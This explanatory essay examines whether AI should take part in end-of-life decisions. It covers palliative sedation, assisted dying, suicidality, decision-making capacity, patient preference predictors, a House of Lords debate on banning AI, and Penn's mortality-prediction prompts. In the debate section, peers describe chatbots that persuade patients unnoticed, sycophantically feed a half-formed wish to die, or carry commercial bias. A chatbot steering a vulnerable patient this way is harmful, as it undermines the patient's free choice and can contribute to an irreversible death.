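# Should AI Systems Take Part in End-of-Life Decision Conversations?

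## The decisions at the end of life and the roles AI could play

End-of-life decisions are the choices that patients, families and clinicians make about medical care when an illness is likely to end in death. They include whether to start, refuse or stop a treatment, how far to relieve suffering if that makes the patient less alert, and who will speak for a patient who no longer can. In a growing number of countries, a patient may also ask for medical help to die.

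Artificial intelligence (AI) has entered end-of-life care in several ways. People ask chatbots about dying. Hospitals use software to identify patients whose doctors should raise the subject. Researchers have tested an AI voice that asks seriously ill patients what matters to them, and others have proposed models that would predict what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Whether AI should have any of these roles depends a good deal on which decision is being made, and the decisions are easy to confuse.

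### One illness, several decisions

Helen, an invented 76-year-old patient, has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which slowly makes it harder to breathe. After her second hospital stay in a year, her doctor asks what she would want if she became too ill to say. Helen names her daughter to decide for her and writes that she would accept a breathing machine for a few days but not for months. This process of discussing and recording the care a person would want after losing the ability to decide is called advance care planning. The document Helen signs is an advance directive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, a directive may name a surrogate, the person who will decide for the patient, or it may give instructions, in which case people often call it a living will.

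Helen's talk with her doctor was a serious illness conversation, a structured talk between a clinician and a seriously ill patient about prognosis, goals and fears. She is lucky to have had it early. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, cite US figures showing that only 37% of seriously ill older adults report having had such a conversation with a physician, and that it comes on average 33 days before death.

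That winter Helen arrives at the emergency department with an infection, frightened and short of breath, and sees a doctor she has never met. The doctor has minutes to choose between putting a tube into her airway, which may prolong her life but reduce its quality, and focusing on her comfort. Rahman and colleagues open with almost the same scene, and point out that the doctor is more likely to lack a record of the patient's wishes than any clinical fact. If Helen can still speak, she can refuse the tube, or accept it and later ask the doctors to stop. Under US law, according to *Complexities of competency and informed consent*, a doctor usually cannot ignore a patient's choice, even if the doctor thinks it unwise. The exceptions are narrow, such as an emergency or a judge's finding that the patient is legally incompetent.

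Comfort care treats pain, breathlessness and anxiety for their own sake. Helen can have it after refusing the tube, and she could have had it much earlier, alongside her other treatment. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients who start palliative care early, especially those with advanced cancer, have a better quality of life and become more willing to discuss what they want at the end. It also gives an estimate that 75% of people nearing the end of life could benefit from palliative care, though only a minority get it.

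When clinicians have no method likely to relieve a patient's suffering in an acceptable time and without unacceptable side effects, they call the suffering refractory and may offer palliative sedation. This means using medication, under monitoring, to lower the patient's consciousness only as far as relief requires, which is close to the definition that an international panel of experts agreed in *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024). Sedation can be light or deep, and it can be temporary, but deep sedation for moderate symptoms falls outside the definition. The panel also agreed that the aim is to relieve suffering, not to shorten life. By the framework's estimate, sedation precedes 10–18% of the deaths of palliative care patients in Europe. The experts found it harder to establish that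 nothing else will help when the suffering is psychological or existential rather than physical, because such distress comes and goes and people may adapt to it.

Together these make up the palliative choices: decisions about comfort care and about starting, refusing or stopping treatment near the end of life.

Assisted dying, by contrast, means ending a patient's life at the patient's request with medical help. The definition that Parliament added to Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) in 2016 covers two forms. In the clinician-administered form, a doctor or nurse practitioner gives the drug. In the self-administered form, the clinician prescribes or provides it and the patient takes it. Whether Helen could ask for either depends on where she lives. Canadians say "medical assistance in dying", or MAID, while many opponents say "assisted suicide" or "euthanasia", and the choice of term often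 reveals the speaker's view. Assisted dying and palliative sedation are usually distinguished by intent. Clinicians who sedate a patient do not intend to end the patient's life, according to *Family members' experiences of palliative sedation* (2026).

### Why suicidality comes into it

Suicidality means thoughts, plans or acts aimed at ending one's own life. Seriously ill people can be suicidal, like anyone else, and their words alone may not show it.

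Suppose that Helen, awake at two in the morning, types to a chatbot that she cannot go on like this. She may be tired of hospitals and want no more admissions. She may dread the next bad night, and better comfort care could help her a great deal. She may have a wish to hasten death, which is a seriously ill person's wish to die sooner than the illness would cause, whether or not she asks anyone to help. She may want to know the law on assisted dying. Or she may be suicidal and need somebody with her now. A clinician ought to respect a considered refusal of treatment, but ought to protect a suicidal patient and treat what lies behind the suicidality. Mistaking either one for the other does harm, and a chatbot has only the typed words to go on, without an examination, a medical record or a relative nearby.

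In Harvard Medical School's *Should AI Be Used in End-Of-Life Medical Decisions?*, Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs the school's Center for Bioethics, gives the clinical reason for caution. Many people with certain cancers are also depressed, and a patient who wants to die will often think differently once treatment eases the symptoms. People also recover hope after injuries they had thought they could not bear. But she does not think every wish to die is a symptom. Patients who have lived for years with a progressive neurological disease often sense when they have reached their limit, and they are neither depressed nor frightened.

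Experts disagree about how far a request for assisted dying can be distinguished from suicidality. Canada's Criminal Code makes it a crime to aid a suicide but exempts doctors and nurse practitioners who provide assisted dying under the conditions it sets.

People having thoughts of suicide can get help at any hour by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

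### Decision-making capacity

Helen's choices are hers to make only if she has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. The most familiar definition in medicine is Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum's list of four abilities, which Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) set out in *Assessment of decisional capacity*.

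When the decision is about a breathing tube, Helen shows understanding if she can explain what the tube does and what will probably happen without it. She shows appreciation if she accepts that all this applies to her; a patient who understands every word but insists that her lungs are healthy lacks it. Helen shows reasoning if she can coherently compare the options by their consequences. Finally, she has to evidence a choice, which means making her decision known.

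The legal test in England and Wales, set out in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, uses a slightly different set of four abilities: to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision by any means. Someone who cannot do one of these because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain lacks capacity for that matter at that time. Retaining the information for a short while can be enough. Because capacity depends on the decision and the time, Helen might be able to name her daughter as surrogate over breakfast but be unable to weigh the case for sedation that evening, when she has a high fever.

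The Act expressly forbids inferring incapacity from an unwise decision, but a clearly stated decision does not prove capacity either. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* reports tests of the separate abilities in which patients scored less than half of what several of the understanding and reasoning items required, yet most could state which treatment they chose. For any system that works from text, a lucid message is therefore good evidence that a patient can express a choice, but much weaker evidence of the other three abilities.

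Under the law on ordinary treatment, clinicians assume that an adult has capacity and test it formally only if they have a reason for doubt. For assisted dying, however, many ethicists and clinicians call for an assessment of every person who asks. Kupsch and colleagues found 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment and examined five of them closely for use with requests for assisted suicide (in their usage, the self-administered form). None could be used without limitations or adjustments. The instruments are designed for patients choosing among treatments, so they cover, for example, whether the patient acknowledges the treatment options. Some critics object to the four abilities themselves as too purely intellectual and want assessors to consider values and emotions as well. In practice, many clinicians use no standard procedure, and their own moral views may affect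 what they find.

The timing of capacity loss can also exclude people from assisted dying. US assisted-dying laws require both capacity and a prognosis of six months or less. People with dementia have capacity early in the disease but have lost it by the time they have that prognosis, as Pope, Wechkin and colleagues (2026) describe in an essay for the Hastings Center for Bioethics.

### Deciding for someone who cannot

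If Helen is unconscious, her daughter has to decide for her, using one of two standards: substituted judgement, which means choosing what Helen would have chosen in these circumstances, or best interests, which means choosing what would be good for her. On the orthodox view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the daughter should follow Helen's advance directive if there is one. Otherwise, she should work out what Helen would have chosen from what Helen said and valued, and use best interests only if nobody knows enough to do that.

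The two standards often lead to the same answer, but the encyclopedia describes a case in which they conflict. A woman who takes great pride in her intellect learns that she may develop Alzheimer's disease. She finds the idea of living with dementia degrading and writes that she does not want her life prolonged in that state. Years later, she has dementia and no longer cares about her intellect, but she likes gardening and music and is attached to the people around her. If she then gets an infection that doctors could easily treat, her surrogate should refuse treatment under substituted judgement, because that is what she decided before she had dementia, but accept it under best interests, because she enjoys her life now.

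Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Ronald Dworkin held that the earlier self has authority, because only she could run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska answered that if a person can still value things, her values keep their authority even when she is too confused to act on them. On Jaworska's view, the surrogate should help the woman live by what she cares about now, as long as she values those things and is not merely attached to them.

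English law blends the two standards. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires whoever decides for a person without capacity to act in that person's best interests. In working out what those are, they must consider the person's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's own decision. For decisions about life-sustaining treatment, they must not be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death.

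This disagreement affects how useful an AI's prediction would be. A model trained on the woman's old letters might predict very accurately what she would have said at 60. That would answer the question under substituted judgement, but it would be of little help to a surrogate who thinks the woman in the garden should take priority.

### Five roles for AI

The simplest role is giving information. General-purpose chatbots already tell anyone who asks what a ventilator does, what a hospice offers and what the law on assisted dying is. This role probably reaches more people than any other, and clinicians don't supervise it.

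A second use of AI is to prompt a clinician. Software reads the medical record, estimates, for instance, the patient's risk of dying within some months, and alerts the doctor that it may be time for a serious illness conversation, without the patient having to interact with it. Zaidi and colleagues reviewed 121 studies of machine learning in palliative care, 51 of them mainly about predicting death or survival. Most of the 121 went no further than development on existing data, but 21 reached prospective deployment, meaning that the software was used in the clinic or tested within clinical work. One of these was a randomised trial of alerts meant to bring about serious illness conversations. Similar software exists for suicidality. Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a statistical model to identify veterans at high risk so that clinicians can contact them.

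AI can also talk with the patient. Rahman and colleagues built a voice agent, ED GOAL-AI, and 55 older patients in an emergency department used it on a tablet. It asked five questions, including what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time became short. Its designers instructed it to leave diagnosis, prognosis and treatment to the clinicians. Forty-nine of the patients finished the conversation, which took four and a half minutes on average. AI has a wider range of roles in mental health care. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) describes agents for triage, symptom checking and support for therapy. People who are suicidal also confide in general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed as clinical services.

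A more ambitious use of AI would be to predict what an incapacitated patient would want, which surrogates often misjudge. A patient preference predictor (PPP) would estimate this from the preferences of people similar in characteristics such as age, religion and earlier experience of illness. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writings and records. No one had built a working prototype for the clinic when *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the arguments.

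The remaining role is judging eligibility, above all whether a person has the capacity to make the decision. In this role, the AI's judgment could allow or prevent an irreversible act.

| Role | Palliative choices | Assisted dying | Suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | In use, through public chatbots | In use, through public chatbots | In use, for example to point people to crisis lines |
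| Prompting a clinician | In use in some hospitals; more on trial | None known | In use in some health systems |
| Talking with the patient | On trial | No clinical system known | In use, mostly through chatbots built for other purposes |
| Predicting an absent patient's wishes | Only proposed | None known; the patient normally has to make the request | Does not arise |
| Judging eligibility | Only proposed, for assessing capacity | Only proposed, for assessing capacity | Does not arise; a suicidal person needs care, not a ruling |

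In practice, the rows can overlap. Helen might ask a chatbot what palliative sedation is, then whether it would be right for her, then whether she is being a burden to her daughter. Within three messages, the chatbot has gone from providing information to taking part in a conversation about her wishes, without anyone having decided that it should.

### Where people disagree

Five positions have formed around these roles. They are not all rivals, and someone who welcomes alerts to doctors may reject every other use.

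- People should hold these conversations, and AI should stay out of them.
- AI should prompt clinicians and leave the talking to them.
- AI should talk with patients about their wishes, so that clinicians know what those wishes are.
- AI should help to predict what patients who cannot speak would have wanted.
- AI should judge whether a person has the capacity to choose assisted dying.

Four questions divide the people who hold them.

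- Can anyone reliably tell a request for assisted dying from suicidality?
- How do chatbots actually respond to people who say they want to die?
- What does the law permit, and who answers for a death in which AI played a part?
- Does automating parts of these decisions change the values behind them?

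## The case for keeping AI out of these conversations

On 30 January 2026 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, debated whether the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill should ban AI from assisted dying. The Bill would have let adults in England and Wales who were expected to die within six months ask for medical help to end their lives, subject to checks by two doctors and a panel. Baroness Coffey, a former Conservative minister, moved Amendment 66, under which AI "must not be used to carry out any functions" in the Act. She told the House that she had made the amendment blunt so that peers would at least discuss the subject (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate*, 2026). She was worried about outsourcing and wanted to avoid "a world of chatbots that removes the human element".

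Few peers defended the wording, but those who did gave most of the reasons people have for keeping AI away from decisions about death. They argued that only a person can want what is good for the patient, that somebody must answer for the decision, that a machine may persuade without anyone noticing, and that some decisions lose their meaning when people hand them over. Some of these reasons count only against a machine that decides, while others also count against one that informs or listens.

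### Why the ban was too broad

Baroness Gerada, a GP, understood that Amendment 66 aimed to stop AI from making the decision about assisted dying, but she called it "unworkable in clinical practice". According to Parallel Parliament's record, she said a patient seeking assisted dying could not even phone the surgery, because its telephone system uses AI. Nor could the patient have computerised records or, in many cases, electronic prescriptions, because pharmacies use AI to check for overmedication and drug interactions. The government's minister added that as AI spreads through the NHS, it may become impossible to separate the systems used for assisted dying from the rest. Patients who chose assisted dying could then be left with older and less safe care than everyone else.

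The Bishop of Hereford suggested a narrower exclusion in a speech published as Church in Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026). He said patients considering assisted dying should keep the benefit of diagnostic tools, which often read scans and X-rays as well as clinicians do, but that a general-purpose AI "still to be developed" should have no part in the decision.

This works well for a scan reader, but much of what people now use falls between his two categories. The chatbots that patients ask about dying are general-purpose systems that already exist. The same language model can also transcribe a consultation, summarise it and draft an opinion on the patient's capacity, so a rule based on the kind of system would have to allow all three or forbid all three. A rule based on what the system is doing could allow some of these uses and forbid others.

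Another peer came closer to such a rule, saying AI could inform the decision but a human had to make it. Lord Falconer, who was steering the bill through the Lords, agreed without reservation that the decisions were for doctors and the panel to make. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, Coffey withdrew her amendment. The bill ran out of time in April before she could bring it back.

The agreement about inputs doesn't settle how much influence an AI should have. If Helen talks to a chatbot every night for a month and then tells her doctor that she has made up her mind, the chatbot still counts as only an input, even though it may have shaped her decision.

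### Willing another person's good

The bishop wanted people to decide because, he said, decisions about assisted dying call for intelligence, wisdom and love. He followed the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in defining love as "to will the good of the other". On this view, a machine can produce a kind sentence, but it doesn't want anything for the patient. When Helen says she doesn't want to be a burden, someone who cares about her may hear a request for reassurance and will want to find out whether it is one. The bishop thought AI could never replace human judgment, however sophisticated it became.

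Catholic teaching takes a similar position. *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025, argues that human intelligence includes, in the words of a Commonweal writer, "loving, choosing, and desiring". Renzo Pegoraro and Bernard Ars quoted the note's view that people should never delegate treatment decisions to AI in the Vatican's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025). They welcomed AI as an aid to diagnosis, but feared that its successes would gradually lead people to see medicine only as a technique for curing, when it also supports patients whom no technology can help.

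One can accept much of this without opposing assisted dying. Chris Jones, an emeritus associate professor of theology at Stellenbosch University, believes competent patients are entitled to choose it. But in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone*, he argues that dying is a relational process shaped by presence and recognition, which machines cannot fully replicate. In *Recognising dying*, Lester, Tavabie and colleagues expect AI may help clinicians predict dying and act earlier, but they call recognising it "a profoundly human act".

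One difficulty with the argument is that the law does not require doctors to love their patients. The bill asked them to establish matters such as the prognosis, the patient's capacity and the absence of pressure. A locum who feels nothing in particular for Helen can still do that properly. The bishop might reply that the locum is at least capable of concern, and that Helen is entitled to a decision-maker who is. That is a reasonable view of what patients are owed, but it would not show that a machine's assessment was wrong.

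For anyone who shares the view, it rules out AI as a decider. It is a much weaker objection to AI as a source of information, since a leaflet about palliative sedation can be useful without willing anyone's good. Whether it applies to AI as a listener depends on what the patient wants. The voice agent that Rahman and colleagues tested in an emergency department asked a handful of prepared questions, and a machine may do that perfectly well without caring about the patient. But if a frightened patient wants company, the argument implies that a chatbot can only imitate it. Pegoraro and Ars go further than the bishop on this point and want doctors to warn patients about using generative AI as a psychological adviser.

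Pope Leo XIV wrote that people who talk to chatbots may lose the desire to seek out other people, according to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). If that happened to dying patients, it would be a reason to keep AI from listening to them even if every conversation went well. Unlike the bishop's claim about love, the Pope's claim is a prediction that studies of patients could disprove.

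### What a person in the room can notice

There is also a more practical argument for human presence. Just before they reached Amendment 66, peers discussed whether doctors should be able to assess requests for assisted dying by video. Lord Empey quoted Martin Vernon of the British Geriatrics Society, who had told a committee that assessing someone remotely is "nigh-on impossible" if the person has complex needs. Lord Blencathra said that a doctor on video might miss a hesitation, a whispered instruction or a relative sitting out of view. A system that works only from text would miss even more.

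One peer disagreed, having assessed thousands of patients remotely during the pandemic "with no evidence of increased coercion or harm". That experience carries some weight, but an assessor who failed to notice coercion would also have seen no evidence of it.

Doctors miss a great deal too. Baroness O'Loan, who had co-signed Amendment 66, argued that AI is ill-equipped to read body language and discomfort, and also said that doctors suspect only 5% of elder abuse cases. She meant this as a reason to insist on professional judgment, but it also gives reason to doubt how well that judgment works. Lord Stevens, a former head of the NHS in England, raised a similar concern about prognosis. He cited a study of 98,000 people in London in which clinicians were right 74% of the time about whether a patient would live for two weeks and 83% of the time about whether a patient would live more than a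 year. They were right only 32% of the time about survival of weeks or months, the range that matters for a six-month limit.

The argument from presence is that someone in the room can judge the patient more accurately, so how far it excludes AI depends on what is being compared. It is a good reason to distrust any system that judges capacity or coercion from typed words, but not to refuse one that gives the doctor in the room a better prognosis.

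### Someone to answer for the decision

Falconer made the accountability argument. Under the bill, a doctor or panel member who failed in their duties could go to prison for up to five years, and he said "it is very difficult to imagine how you could put a machine in prison". He concluded that the bill already required human decisions and probably did not need to say so more clearly.

O'Loan pointed out that accountability is especially important in assisted dying because the patient, the main witness to what happened in the consulting room, is dead afterwards and cannot complain, appeal or correct the record. The threat of having to explain oneself later is therefore a more important safeguard than elsewhere in medicine. She also quoted the legal scholar Hannah van Kolfschooten, who has warned that if AI fails in this setting, responsibility could end up somewhere between the manufacturer,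 the healthcare provider and even the patient.

O'Loan told peers that there had already been a proposal in the Netherlands to have AI carry out assisted deaths where doctors were unwilling. This seems to overstate the source. The article Coffey recommended at the end of the debate matches *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (2025), which explores what Dutch law would permit. It mentions the possibility, then questions whether assigning the act to a machine could count as the due medical care that Dutch law requires. Jones writes that no jurisdiction allows autonomous AI systems to perform assisted dying.

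Falconer's remark establishes who would be punished, but not whether that person would have made the judgment. Suppose a doctor receives a machine's assessment that Helen has capacity, spends two minutes with her and signs. The doctor is the legal decision-maker and can be imprisoned, but the judgment came from the machine. Another peer asked Falconer how he would stop "a time-poor doctor" from using AI as a shortcut in this way. In Parallel Parliament's record, Lord Wolfson, speaking from the opposition front bench, said that the use of AI tends to grow by increments, without anyone consciously choosing it. *Relational–temporal dignity at the end of life* describes how this could lead to clinicians supervising a machine's recommendations and no longer interpreting their patients' stories.

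An accountable human is therefore necessary but may not be enough. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for designing and reporting AI tools in palliative care, draws the same lesson from the Liverpool Care Pathway, which did not involve AI. The pathway was a well-intentioned British framework for looking after dying patients. Clinicians came to apply it as a mandatory protocol, which contributed to harm even though they were answerable for their patients throughout. An independent review recommended replacing it with individualised care. The checklist therefore requires a clinician to explicitly authorise any start or withdrawal of an end-of-life pathway by an AI tool, and the hospital to keep an audited trail and be able to reverse the step.

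The argument rules out AI as the decision-maker and puts conditions on its other roles. A hospital can meet those conditions for software that its own staff use, but they are harder to meet for public chatbots. If a nurse misinforms Helen about sedation, the nurse answers to an employer and a regulator, whereas the chatbot Helen uses at home has no professional standing. But that could be a reason to make the company answerable, not necessarily to stop the chatbot from explaining what sedation is.

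### Persuasion that nobody notices

Most safeguards around assisted dying assume that pressure comes from people. For example, a doctor asks the relatives to leave, then asks the patient whether the wish is really hers. Baroness Berridge pointed out that the bill did not deal with pressure from anything other than a person, and that AI allows coercion to be better hidden. To show how hard it is to know who is speaking, she described an online service used by her GP practice that had told her how long she could take an over-the-counter drug. She wondered only later whether the answer had come from her GP or from an AI tool.

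O'Loan described how a chatbot might persuade a patient without anybody intending it, for example by listing assisted dying ahead of palliative care when asked about options. She called the danger "automated coercion" and cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that larger models are more persuasive. Another peer worried less about malevolent chatbots than about agreeable ones, which take up whatever interest a user expresses and offer more of the same. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear, known as sycophancy, would be dangerous for a patient whose wish to die is still half-formed.

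Money could also affect the advice. In a Fox News piece opposing a proposal to let AI speak for incapacitated patients, Anthony DiGiorgio and a fellow neurosurgeon asked who would build and maintain such a system. An insurer's system might lean towards withdrawing life support to save money, while a hospital's might lean towards expensive treatment because it brings in revenue. Families would have no way to know that money had influenced the advice.

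Falconer answered that the bill required doctors to talk with the patient in the preliminary discussion and again at both assessments. He called these safeguards the antidote to AI's persuasiveness. They would catch some cases, but the doctors check for a clear and settled wish, and weeks of private conversation with an agreeable chatbot could produce one. To detect this, a doctor would have to ask Helen where she had been getting her information and what she had been told, and Falconer mentioned no such requirement in his reply.

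Amendment 66 would not have solved the problem either, because it covered functions under the Act, and a patient who consults a chatbot at home is not performing one. It came closest through Clause 5, which allowed doctors to direct a patient to somewhere she could get information and have the preliminary discussion. O'Loan feared that this could be a chatbot. So the amendment would have stopped a doctor's software from transcribing the consultation but would not have affected Helen's nightly conversations. Falconer promised amendments on digital advertising of assisted dying, though they did not mention AI specifically. He thought his remaining concern, the safe operation of medical devices, might not be an AI problem.

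Of the arguments for exclusion, this one applies most to AI as an informant and listener. It also applies beyond assisted dying, since a chatbot could just as quietly steer someone towards or away from a ventilator. But relatives and doctors also influence patients, often without meaning to, and the order of the options in a hospital leaflet may too. The special risk with a chatbot is that nobody else hears the conversation. This risk supports testing how chatbots present the options, and keeping a record that the patient can choose to show her doctor, at least as much as it supports a ban. One peer thought that a chatbot that talked to a patient over a long period could help detect coercion by others.

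### Decisions that lose their meaning when delegated

DiGiorgio and his colleague also had an objection that would apply even if the machine were perfectly honest and accurate. They argued that a surrogate is "entrusted to judge and decide", not just to repeat what the patient would have said. They sympathized with surrogates, who face fear and possible regret, but thought that handing the job to a computer was abdication. If Helen's daughter asks a program what her mother would want and signs whatever it prints, she may get the right answer, but she will not have made the decision and may later feel that she took no part in it.

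The most careful version of this argument comes from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, in a position paper on using AI to reconstruct the wishes of patients who lack capacity. *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) responds to a 2024 article by Brender, Smith and Block, which considered patients who had left no advance directive and had nobody who could reliably speak for them. In one scenario, AI would search recordings of the patient's earlier conversations with clinicians for signs of what the patient wanted. In the other, it would assemble a "social portrait" from the patient's purchases, social media and other digital traces.

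The committee rejected the proposal "in its current form", partly because it doubted that the results would be reliable. Patients may censor themselves if they know that others could replay their words. A transcript leaves out tone, pauses and facial expressions. If a patient spoke vaguely in nine conversations and plainly in the tenth, software might discount the tenth as unusual, although it is the one that matters. People also change their minds, and when they are ill they often choose differently from how they said they would in a hypothetical illness. The social portrait may be unreliable too, because people visit websites and buy things for many reasons, including prompts from an algorithm.

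Several of these objections also apply to human surrogates. A daughter's memory is selective, and an advance directive written at 60 is as static as a recording. Better technology might resolve others, since a system could analyse video as well as text. On reliability alone, the committee has shown that the tools need to be tested against surrogates' performance.

The committee's second set of reasons does not depend on accuracy. The committee conceded that clinicians often have too little training and time to talk about dying, but it expected such tools to make this worse. A busy doctor has less reason to ask about a patient's wishes if software can work them out later. The committee also quoted a 2017 Italian law under which time spent communicating with a patient "constitutes time of care". By that definition, a doctor who skips the conversation withholds some of the care, however accurate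 the software is.

This argument seems weaker for the patients Brender and colleagues had in mind. If Helen had no daughter and had told nobody what she wanted, there would be no family deliberation for an AI to displace. The committee also worried that an AI profile might contradict the family's account and distress them, but that would happen mainly if hospitals used the tool for patients who have families. The remaining concern, that the tool would affect doctors' habits earlier in the illness, is plausible, and hospitals could measure the effect.

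The committee described its analysis as provisional, warned against rejecting AI out of prejudice, and encouraged clinicians to help develop tools that support the relationship with the patient. Any use as "decision support" would need clear accountability, auditing and oversight. By this standard, software that explains a treatment or leads a doctor to sit down with the patient is acceptable. An AI that conducts the conversation is acceptable only if the doctor then talks more with the patient. The argument rules out letting AI stand in for the surrogate.

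### When nobody is free to talk

Berridge was most concerned about staffing. She expected few practitioners to take part in assisted dying. She read from a public letter, signed by all of Plymouth's senior palliative medicine doctors, which warned that the bill would significantly worsen local services. She said the temptation to use AI will grow where few doctors are willing to take part. She also suspected that such a small group would provide poor material for training AI.

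For assisted dying, this is a good reason to settle the limits before the shortage begins. Under a strict rule, some eligible patients might wait too long or never find a doctor. Falconer raised a similar objection to compulsory face-to-face meetings. But many supporters of excluding AI would accept delay to ensure that an irreversible act is handled with care.

Delay does a different kind of harm in palliative care. Excluding AI from a serious illness conversation protects its human character only if a person is going to conduct it, and Rahman and colleagues noted that most seriously ill older Americans have not had one. Doctors still have to treat these patients when they arrive in an emergency. If nobody has asked Helen about the breathing tube, she may get one she would have refused.

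Someone who is suicidal can usually reach a person, because crisis lines answer through the night, when Helen's own doctor does not. A chatbot that refused to respond at all would miss the chance to tell her about them. It needs to listen well enough to recognise that she may be in danger, and then help her reach someone who can stay with her.

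## The case for AI that prompts clinicians and leaves the talking to them

Few patients have a serious illness conversation in time, partly because doctors don't realise how near death may be. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) cite research in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within 6 to 12 months. Supporters of AI prompts want software to alert the clinician, who would still decide whether to raise the subject and would hold the conversation. Lester and colleagues imagine a doctor opening a patient's record and seeing "Could they be dying?" where hospital software now shows a prompt about sepsis.

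Brendel, the Harvard bioethicist, takes roughly this view in the Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* She thinks AI could help because it can process far more information than a doctor, without the fear or personal ties that may bias a doctor's estimate. It might give a newly diagnosed patient an idea of how impaired she will become and whether doctors can control her pain. But Brendel is less optimistic about using language models to assess capacity or work out what a patient would have wanted.

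Brendel warns against using an "is" to settle an "ought". If AI put a patient's chance of survival below 5%, she would not know from that alone what to do. She would view the figure differently for the victim of a violent assault than for someone who has been ill for years, has had a wonderful life and does not want to go through it all again. When the interviewer asked whether humans should always make these decisions, she called "always" a really strong word, but said she could hardly imagine wanting to give them up.

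The distinction is sound, but a hospital that uses a probability must choose the level at which somebody should act, and that choice is already partly a judgment about what ought to be done.

### From the medical record to the doctor's phone

The University of Pennsylvania's health system has one of the most closely studied mortality models, which it built for cancer outpatients. Its developers began with the records of past patients and knew which of them had died and when. According to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer*, they used 559 structured items from the electronic record, which are coded entries rather than doctors' free-text notes. They trained the model by gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

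For a new patient, the model uses the same 559 items to estimate the probability of death within 180 days. The software runs this calculation every Thursday for patients with appointments the following week. The model's area under the curve is 0.89, which means that, given a random patient who died within 180 days and another who did not, there is about an 89% chance that the model scored the one who died higher. This standard measure covers only how well the model ranks patients, so a doctor can't use it to work out how many of those with high scores will die.

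The hospital then sets a risk threshold, which was 10% at Penn. In the trial by Manz and colleagues, each clinician received a link to a list of the highest-scoring patients above the threshold, up to six. On the morning of each patient's appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a serious illness conversation, unless the clinician had opted out for that patient.

A 10% threshold means most patients on the list will probably live longer than six months. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with cancer, of whom 70 will die within six months. The figures in this table are illustrative, though the row for 10% is close to what happened in Penn's clinics.

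| Threshold for an alert | Patients flagged | Flagged, and die within six months | Flagged, but survive six months | Die without having been flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk | 250 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| 10% risk | 110 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 50% risk | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

At a 10% threshold, nearly two-thirds of the flagged patients are still alive after six months. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 5%, it reaches ten more of the patients who will die, but its doctors have to hold 140 more conversations. If it raises the threshold to 50%, most alerts are for patients who are dying, but the clinic misses 50 of the 70 deaths.

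The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A conversation held two years early does little harm, and Helen lost nothing by naming her daughter before she needed to, so a low threshold makes sense for a reminder. When Parikh, Manz and colleagues tried a model in real time, oncology clinicians judged most of the patients it flagged suitable for a conversation (*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, 2019). But the same list would be dangerous if someone read it as a list of people about to die.

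### What the cancer trials found

Manz and colleagues tested the prompts in 2019 at nine Penn cancer clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinics began with usual care, and every four weeks the researchers switched on the prompts at more of them, in random order, until all had them. This stepped-wedge design let the researchers separate the effect of the prompts from changes happening everywhere. Conversations accompanied 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the prompts and 15.2% afterwards.

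The increase mostly lasted. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the study included 20,506 patients. The conversation rate for high-risk patients was 3.4% without the prompts and 13.5% with them. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, seemed to gain more than others. The share of their appointments that included a conversation rose from 0.9% to 5.2%.

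The effects on later treatment were more mixed. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. But the shares who died in hospital, spent time in intensive care in their last month or enrolled in a hospice stayed about the same. Among the patients the model had flagged, late drug treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could have been chance. The researchers did not measure patients' distress or quality of life, so the trial does not show whether the extra conversations made dying easier.

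It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the increase in conversations. Besides the lists and text messages, clinicians received weekly emails comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and the trial could not separate their effects. Conversations increased even with patients the model had not flagged. Manz and colleagues suggest that the prompts got clinicians used to thinking about prognosis, but the emails may have made them want to catch up with their peers.

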